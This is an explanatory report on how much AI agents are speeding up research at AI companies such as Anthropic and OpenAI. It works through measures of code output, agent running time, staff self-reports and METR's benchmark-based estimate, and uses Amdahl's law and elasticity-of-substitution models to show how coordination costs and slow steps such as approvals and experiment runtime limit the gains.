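# How far automating AI research would speed up innovation cycles, given the costs of coordinating an organisation

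## Innovation cycles, coordination costs and what automation changes

Research automation means handing the work of research and development to AI systems: writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. In 2025 and 2026, the companies that build AI began running much of their own daily research through AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. This does not necessarily make the companies much faster at innovating, because people still have to agree on what to do, pass work to each other, check it and approve it. Code that an agent writes in ten minutes may still wait days for a weekly review meeting.

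Estimates of the overall effect vary widely. Some researchers expect automation to compress years of progress into months, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets out part of the reasoning. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If machines can supply the researchers, this growing difficulty may slow progress only slightly. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the leading AI developer Anthropic, describes a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

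The sceptics expect meetings, reviews, approvals and handovers to absorb most of the gain. They draw on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts limit the overall pace. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this argument in which AI takes over coding and running experiments but cannot come up with whole new research programmes or operate data centres, so progress stays manageable and people stay closely involved. Anthropic, which is not among the sceptics, already reports that its staff push so much code that human code review has become a bottleneck.

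Professional forecasters tend to be cautious. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasting experts gave an 18% chance that the next few years would compress six years' worth of progress (as much as from 2018 to 2024) into two, even if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

More data may not settle the matter soon. At a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away evidence against its view. Someone who expects rapid progress can blame a model's clumsiness with a mouse and keyboard on poor software tools that will soon be fixed, while someone who expects a plateau can say that each newly automated task was easy to specify and grade. The evidence has improved since then. Lorica (2026) reports in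 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. But that doubling could be either the start of a much greater acceleration or most of the speed-up that the slow steps will ever allow.

### The innovation cycle

An innovation cycle runs from choosing an idea to building the result into a product, model or process. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sorts more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. These categories, inspired by O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs task by task, are a convenient way to divide the cycle. OpenAI uses the same six phases to classify the work of its own agents in *Research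 acceleration* (2026).

Suppose a team thinks it can train a model on less data. In the decide phase, somebody picks this idea over its rivals and gives it people and computing power. In the design phase, the team turns the idea into a planned experiment and an engineering specification. It writes the code and assembles the datasets in the build phase, then launches the training and evaluation runs and keeps the hardware working in the run phase. In the analysis phase, it determines whether the gain is real or a fluke of a small test, which can take a long time. In the communicate phase, it reports what it found, collects feedback and gets a decision. The cycle closes only when the new method is in an actual model, so integration also belongs at the end.

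Real projects loop back to earlier stages. After a crashed run, the team returns to building, and after a disappointing analysis, it returns to deciding. OpenAI notes that a failure at any point can delay the whole loop.

Epoch AI's scheme treats deciding as a separate phase, which matters for studying coordination because a group has to choose among projects together. An earlier scheme, which Toner and colleagues take from a small study of AI researchers and engineers, has categories for creating hypotheses and for studying other people's work, but none for choosing how to allocate money and computers. Deciding is also the phase that agents have affected least, since high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write.

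Automation can increase an organisation's throughput, the number of projects it finishes per month, without shortening its cycle time, the calendar time one project takes to pass through the innovation cycle. A firm that uses agents to run twenty projects at once instead of five may finish four times as many per month, while each project takes as long as before because it still waits for the same approvals.

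An episode at OpenAI shows how cycle time and throughput can diverge. On 7 August 2026 the company put extra security restrictions on its Astra model, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in the category of training that OpenAI analysed. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop, and total use hardly changed. Computing power is an input, so these figures don't directly measure finished projects. Still, they show fairly clearly that particular projects had to wait while the organisation as a whole stayed busy. The more useful measure for a forecaster depends on the research. Cycle time governs progress when every experiment builds on the result of the last one, while throughput matters more when a firm has a long queue of unrelated ideas.

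### Three speed-ups that people confuse

A statement such as "AI makes our researchers four times faster" can refer to at least three quantities. Task speed-up is how many times faster people finish one kind of task with AI than without it. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work, without AI, to match what they now get done with it. Progress speed-up is how many times faster the organisation's final results improve than they did before.

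Automating one task can produce very different values for task speed-up, labour uplift and the overall rate of improvement. For example, a home baker is trying to perfect a white loaf, changing the recipe each time according to how the last loaf tasted. Each trial takes four hours: 20 minutes of kneading, 20 minutes of weighing, shaping, tasting and taking notes, and 3 hours and 20 minutes while the dough rises and bakes without her. She then buys a food processor that kneads the dough in two minutes, a task speed-up of 10. Her own work per loaf falls from 40 minutes to 22. Her labour uplift is about 1.8, because she would have to work about 1.8 times as fast to match this without the machine. A trial still takes 3 hours and 42 minutes, so her recipe improves only about 1.08 times as fast as before.

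She could respond by baking four variants at once. That would quadruple her throughput without shortening her cycle time, but she couldn't use what she learned from tasting one loaf to improve the other three.

The same gap is large in AI research, and its size is disputed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commentary from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers the guess that researchers would have to work around five times faster to double the overall rate of progress.

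### Coordination costs

Coordination cost is the time and resources that an organisation spends on agreeing, informing, handing over, supervising and combining work. A baker who works alone has none, while a laboratory with hundreds of researchers has a great deal. AI agents do not affect all of these activities in the same way.

People have to agree on which ideas deserve staff and computing power, and this gets harder when ideas are easy to produce in large numbers. Anthropic describes an explosion of new initiatives, tools and simulations, far more than it has the capacity to pursue, so somebody has to turn most of them down. People also have to keep each other informed through status reports, documentation and many small questions. Agents seem to reduce this work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one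 team stopped holding the sessions.

Waiting also lengthens cycle time. At each handover, work can sit idle until a reviewer has time, the computing cluster has room or a manager signs off. A survey of how researchers spend their hours will miss this waiting because it takes no effort.

Supervision grows as firms delegate more. Over roughly the first half of 2026, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a similar pattern outside the AI companies in *Science at the Frontier*. They analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists, and found that the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests.

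The separate pieces of work also have to be combined. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical model of people working with agents, treats this integration as a cost separate from the effort of keeping colleagues' intentions consistent, and assumes that it rises with the agents' output because there is more to combine. *From Replacement to Orchestration* (2026), which deals with corporate research, uses the term "research debt" for the misaligned experimental results that build up when a firm neglects integration and autonomous systems work without an adequate organisation around them.

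Some coordination, such as review, is worth the time it takes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A firm that skips review to save a week may well lose that week later, when other work depends on the mistake. An estimate of coordination costs should therefore not assume that a sensible firm would eliminate them.

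### What agents do in late 2026, and what people still decide

By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing, without human help, an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success varies widely with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Here "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system,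 but this division of work is changing. OpenAI researchers credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but told interviewers that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one of them had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

### An example firm

A hypothetical firm, with figures invented for easy arithmetic, illustrates these quantities. Before the firm brings in any AI agents, its innovation cycle takes 100 working days.

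| Phase | What happens | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Managers compare proposals and allocate people and computing power | 15 |
| Design | Researchers plan the experiment and write specifications | 10 |
| Build | Engineers write code and prepare data | 25 |
| Run experiments | The team launches tests, watches them and repeats those that fail | 30 |
| Analyse | Researchers work out whether the effect is real | 10 |
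| Communicate and integrate | The team reports, gets approval and builds the result into the product | 10 |

The phases follow one another without overlap, and their lengths are measured in calendar days, including waiting time. The fifteen days spent on a decision may include much less than fifteen days of thought, since the proposal may sit in someone's inbox for much of that time.

Anyone who wants to estimate how much faster this firm could innovate, or a real one, has to take the steps in order, since each needs the result of those before it:

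1. Measure the speed-up that AI already delivers, keeping task speed-up, labour uplift and progress speed-up apart.
2. Find the limiting steps, meaning those that most restrict the pace of the whole cycle.
3. Convert the extra research labour into progress, allowing for the computing power that experiments need.
4. Estimate what coordination costs now and how agents will change it.
5. Test whether the limits that economists have proposed on managers' attention, and so on the size of firms, would bind.
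6. Combine the results into a forecast, and check it against what happens.

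## Measuring the speed-up in AI laboratories

AI companies know a lot about how much their agents do, because their systems log every code change and every hour an agent runs. They know less about how much sooner their researchers finish a piece of work, and even less about how much faster the resulting models improve. The most precise figures they published in 2026 are therefore the hardest to relate to innovation.

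### Code and running time

Anthropic counts the lines of code that each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase per day. This number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of suggesting snippets for an engineer to paste, and climbed faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (Elsewhere, Anthropic's essay gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the rise since 2024 slightly larger.) By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

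The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. People also take on work they would otherwise have skipped when code is easy to produce. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but no manager would have given an engineer four years for them, so they did not save four years of labour.

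Writing code is also only one part of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. The assumption about quality looks reasonable, since many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. The assumption about conciseness is more doubtful, because an agent may use more lines than a person would for the same job.

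OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. It reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In May, the agents' total running time was still below total human working hours.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever comes of it, so this figure doesn't mean there are three extra researchers for every human one. Suppose a researcher sets four agents on the same bug overnight, and each runs for eight hours. One of them finds a fix that would have taken her two hours in the morning. This counts as four agent-workdays, but it saves her a quarter of one workday. Running time can also understate output, because an agent sometimes does in an hour what would take a person a day. It shows how much people delegate, but it can't be converted into output without knowing what the agents achieved.

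The 3.1 figure is also a total for the whole research organisation, where use is very uneven. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI per day at list prices, while those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The number of experiments per active experimenter is a little closer to research output. It reached a record in August 2026, in a series that starts in January 2025, and it rose along with the use of Codex. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, and researchers with more of it would have run more experiments anyway. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind all of these counts.

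### How much faster individual tasks go

Measuring a task speed-up properly requires timing the same kind of task with and without AI. The companies have mostly published single cases. In one, a routine software upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days, which makes the task speed-up roughly 8 to 12 if a day means eight working hours, but the company chose this case because it went well.

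Some published speed-ups measure how much faster code runs after an AI has improved it, rather than how quickly the AI completes a task. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure measures the quality of Claude's work and doesn't mean that Claude does an engineer's job 52 times faster.

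The speed-up can also be impossible to express as a single number. In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They worked in parallel, so the elapsed time was far less than 800 hours, and they reached a result that the humans had not. The method then failed to carry over cleanly to full-size models, so it is hard to say how much useful work the 97% represents.

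Success rates are available for far more tasks than these cases cover, but converting one into a task speed-up also requires the time spent delegating and the time lost when the agent fails. As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher could do a task by hand in three hours, or spend 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work. If the agent fails, she discards its work and does the task herself. At a success rate of 46%, OpenAI's October figure for tasks of this length, she spends on average 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or about 117 minutes, which is a task speed-up of about 1.5. The speed-up would be 3.1 at the 79% success rate that OpenAI's agents reach in monitoring training runs, and less than 1.2 at the 25% they reach in writing the code that serves a model. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore saves less than half the work, because the researcher has to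 instruct it and check its work whether or not it succeeds.

Real researchers can do better than this by rescuing failing attempts, and OpenAI's researchers often step in on longer tasks. An intervention may take only a minute, but the researcher has to notice the problem and remember what the agent was doing, often while several other agents are running. OpenAI published the number of interventions but not how long they took.

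The success rates also depend on how each company judges success. For its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI system to estimate how long each task would take a person and to decide whether the agent had succeeded, and excluded cases where the outcome was unclear. Anthropic also uses a model as the judge, and counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. By that standard, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies sort different tasks into different categories, so their rates don't show whose agents are better, and each company's trend over time is more informative than the comparison.

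### What researchers report about themselves

Labour uplift is harder to observe than code or task success because nobody can see what the same researcher would have produced in the same month without AI. The companies therefore ask their staff to estimate it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

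The poll asked only about the kinds of projects that people would have been working on anyway, a sensible restriction that should exclude the long-postponed repairs that inflate the count of merged code. Anthropic found the answer plausible but thought the true uplift was somewhat lower. Redwood Research was more doubtful, and asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how long people had spent answering it, since an answer given in ten seconds is only an impression.

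An estimate from outside the companies was much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 by the time of writing. Staff exaggeration may explain some of the gap between 1.6 and 4. But the poll also covered output in general rather than just engineering, and asked about a stronger model than the public had seen.

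By the autumn, the uplift reported from inside AI laboratories had grown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. Cotra, who works at METR, finds this believable because she separately estimates an uplift of about 10 from how fast the models are improving. She points out that an uplift of 10 would be worth more than giving every researcher a team of ten, since ten people never do ten times as much valuable work as one.

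An informal report of 12 is weaker evidence than a poll, and there is good reason to be careful even with the poll. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%, but they had taken about 20% longer with AI than without it.

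These developers were skilled and had just done the work, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. One possible reason is that people judge time partly by effort, and waiting for a model to write code is less tiring than writing it.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the slowdown seen with the models of early 2025 has ended, and newer models speed developers up. Developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more likely to have lasted, since it concerns people and not software, but nobody has been able to repeat the trial properly. METR tried in August 2025 with a larger group of developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do even some of their tasks without AI. METR had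 also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they spent on each task.

The refusals probably make the measured speed-up too small. Suppose AI halves the working time of five developers out of ten and does nothing for the other five, so the average saving is 25%. If the five who benefit stay away, the trial will find no saving. More people will stay away as the tools improve.

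Self-reports can mislead in the other direction too. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February risk report to help argue that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Forecasters can't correct self-reports by dividing them by a standard allowance for optimism, because the size of the error is unknown and its direction may change with the question.

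### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

A speed-up in progress can be measured without self-reports, using a scale for model quality, scores from before and after, and a way to determine what caused the change. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic invited METR in, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI usage. Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased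 models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

The scale was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. Bot Mutiny reports these results:

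| Comparison | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores since October 2025 against its own earlier trend | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, drawing also on unpublished evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

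A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval accounts for random scatter in the scores but not for uncertainty about METR's method of fitting the trend. The wider range shows how much the ratio depends on that method. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up.

The speed-up ratio depends as much on the old pace as on the new one. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If the earlier models were better than their recorded scores, and the true early pace was 13 points a year, the speed-up shrinks from 1.9 to about 1.5 without any change in the recent data. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 that it finds when it includes every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, as in this example, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less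 than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 may be the better guide to Anthropic's own progress. Other developers may also have sped up less, which is another reason not to treat the 1.4 as a correction of the 1.9.

The estimate has also risen as more data came in. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, from about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that the documentation for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. He points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. People outside the company, who can't see the internal models, therefore see the acceleration late.

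In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that was still less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but it mattered because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

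### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can improve faster for reasons other than automation, most obviously more computing power. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

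The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Using METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 instead of 2 gives about 1.7. These figures, rather than 2 and 1.9, should be compared with the poll and the code counts, which also concern what AI contributes.

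These measurements still describe only part of what a laboratory produces. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade automatically. If progress on messier work has accelerated less, the overall speed-up is less than twofold. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind the index, which makes further gains harder to measure.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods have become), several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says METR's reasons for the 80% are also missing. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that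 could help other AI developers.

The missing evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Chan and Huamani report that METR's team also disagreed among themselves. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. However, METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose where they rested on removed material. The best available estimate is that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of about two. METR puts a wide margin on this estimate, and outsiders have to take a good part of it on trust.

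METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration from continuing and, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Chan and Huamani mention computing power and data among the restrictions it considered. This finding counts against the view that Anthropic has already had most of the speed-up it will get, but it does not show that Anthropic has no slow steps. A company with slow steps can still accelerate by improving the other steps or gradually shortening the slow ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks, among other material, so the published version gives little help in locating them. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also expects that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

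METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could do so soon.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. Its researchers thought in March that they were getting four times as much done, and over the year to October its models improved about twice as fast as before. The periods don't match exactly, and if later reports of a twelvefold labour uplift are accurate, that uplift has overtaken the spring figure for code. In either case, model progress has sped up the least, and most of the increase is lost somewhere between merging the code and finishing the model.

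## Finding the steps that limit the cycle

Writing code is only one step of the innovation cycle, which explains part of the gap between Anthropic's code output and the progress of its models.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument behind this law in 1967, about computers with many processors. If a share s of a process becomes a times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

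speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

The denominator is the new length of the process as a fraction of the old one. The example firm's cycle takes 100 working days, of which design, building and analysis take 45. If agents made these three phases ten times faster, the phases would take 4.5 days. The other 55 days would remain, so the cycle would take 59.5 days, a speed-up of 1.68. If agents did the three phases instantly, the cycle would still take 55 days, a speed-up of 1.82.

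Better agents would therefore save this firm little more time in the phases they already do. Speeding up those phases a hundredfold instead of tenfold would save about four more days. Halving the time it takes to run experiments would save fifteen and raise the speed-up to 2.25. Running experiments was already the longest phase, at 30% of the cycle. It takes no longer than before, but it now makes up half of the shorter cycle.

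One can find the limiting step in a real organisation by asking how many days shorter the whole cycle would be if a given step took half as long. Halving a step sometimes saves no time. For example, if a team writes up one experiment while the next is running, writing faster doesn't shorten the cycle.

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also named the running time of experiments as the main constraint in a future where AI makes research labour abundant. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

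More recent figures from OpenAI fit this view. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, reviewed charts that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown by about 900% since July, and code per contributor had also risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This doesn't show that progress has stalled, since researchers may be running better experiments instead of more of them, but it suggests that much of the extra code never leads to extra experiments.

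Software development outside the laboratories shows a similar gap. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites a study of GitHub, the platform where most programmers share their code, in which AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases.

### When work can shift between steps

Amdahl's law holds exactly only if every project needs the same mix of work as before. In practice people change the mix when one ingredient becomes cheap. A team that can write code almost for free might build a simulation to weed out weak ideas, and then run fewer expensive tests. Economists measure how readily such swaps happen with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma):

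σ = percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used / percentage change in their relative cost

If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other research work, and researchers respond by using 0.5% more of it relative to that work, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. At σ = 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Butter and margarine have a high σ, because a cook who has plenty of one hardly needs the other.

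The standard way to put this into a formula is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

output = (s × N^ρ + (1 − s) × O^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here N is the amount of work of the kind that AI speeds up, O is the amount of all other work, and s is the share of time that N took before AI. If people then divide their time in the best possible way, making N a times faster raises total output by

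speed-up = (s × a^(σ − 1) + (1 − s))^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to 0 turns this into Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, where the formula breaks down, the speed-up is a^s. For the example firm, treating its 100 days as effort that it can move freely between phases gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up if design, building and analysis become ten times faster | Limit if they become instant |
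|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.68 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 3.31 |
| 1 | 2.82 | none |
| 2 | 5.05 | none |

These speed-ups are in the rate of progress, so the firm might achieve them by finishing more projects rather than by shortening each one. They also depend on the firm being able to reallocate effort. Much of the 55 days that agents leave untouched is waiting, and nobody can put the days a proposal spends in an inbox to better use. For a firm with a lot of waiting, the top row is probably more accurate than a list of its tasks would suggest.

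### Jones's model of AI in research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (2025), applies the same mathematics to a research team with a fixed budget. Jones divides research into many small tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, and the team spends its money wherever it helps most. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can do, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks. Jones writes this strength as θ (theta), which is the same as ρ in the formula above. A value of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

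Jones mostly works with −1. His earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found values below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. That study compared teams of different people, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also gives an example from his own experience. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. The example is suggestive, though nobody knows how slowly economics would have moved without computers.

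For his calculations, Jones assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, roughly the average in official statistics for rich countries. With θ at −1, he gets these limits:

| Change | Speed-up in progress |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the tasks that machines do now | 1.44 |
| Machines become infinitely productive at all the tasks they do now | 2.25 |
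| They also take over a quarter of the tasks that people do now | 4 |
| They take over 90% of the tasks that people do now | 225 |

The 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5 each. Unlimited output from the machine tasks makes the team's existing human work more productive. The team can also move the third of its budget that it used to spend on machine tasks to more human work. Amdahl's law alone would give only 1.5. Jones compares θ = −1 with Amdahl's law because both combine speeds in an average that the slowest parts dominate, but his teams can also move their money, which raises the limit.

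The figures in the table rise steeply at the end because the last human tasks limit overall progress. Jones calculates that a tenfold acceleration requires machines to take over at least about half of the tasks that people now do, however productive the machines are. If they take over 60%, they must also become about a hundred times more productive than today's research machines. If they take over 80%, a factor of about ten is enough. Even if machines that already do half of all tasks took over the rest at their present productivity, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects large gains in economic growth to come late, because AI must first take over the vast majority of what he calls weak links.

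A forecaster therefore learns more from a list of the tasks AI still can't do than from another record score on a task it can. Benjamin Jones suggests using benchmarks to build that list. One benchmark, PaperBench, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and compares the success and working time of people and AI. But replication doesn't include choosing what to study, which may be the hardest task to hand over to AI.

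Anthropic tested various models on such choices by having them suggest the next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's own choice 51% of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judging Claude rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore improve on some bad decisions but couldn't yet replace the person making them. These were also decisions within a project, which are smaller than the choice of project.

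Two of Jones's assumptions fit AI laboratories poorly. He bases computing's share of the budget on the average research team, but AI laboratories spend a much larger share on it. He also assumes that a team can buy more of any task at a constant price, but extra money can't make a committee meet sooner, even if it can hire more analysts.

### From eight times the code to a more productive researcher

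Jones starts from what AI can do and calculates how much faster research should go. In July 2026, Kwa instead started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output and estimated how much more its researchers were getting done. He assumes that they used to spend half their time coding, about the median answer when he asks people, and that AI helps only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, labour uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

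Nobody knows the elasticity, but in this case it hardly matters. A researcher's code output depends both on how fast she codes and on how much of her time she spends coding. If code is a poor substitute for her other work, she will have moved most of her time to that other work, and can only have produced eight times as much code if coding has become enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, she codes nearly all day, and a modest speed-up is enough. Kwa calculates what each elasticity would imply:

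| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row, partly by coincidence. The effects of a higher elasticity cancel almost exactly when output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and 8 is close to that.

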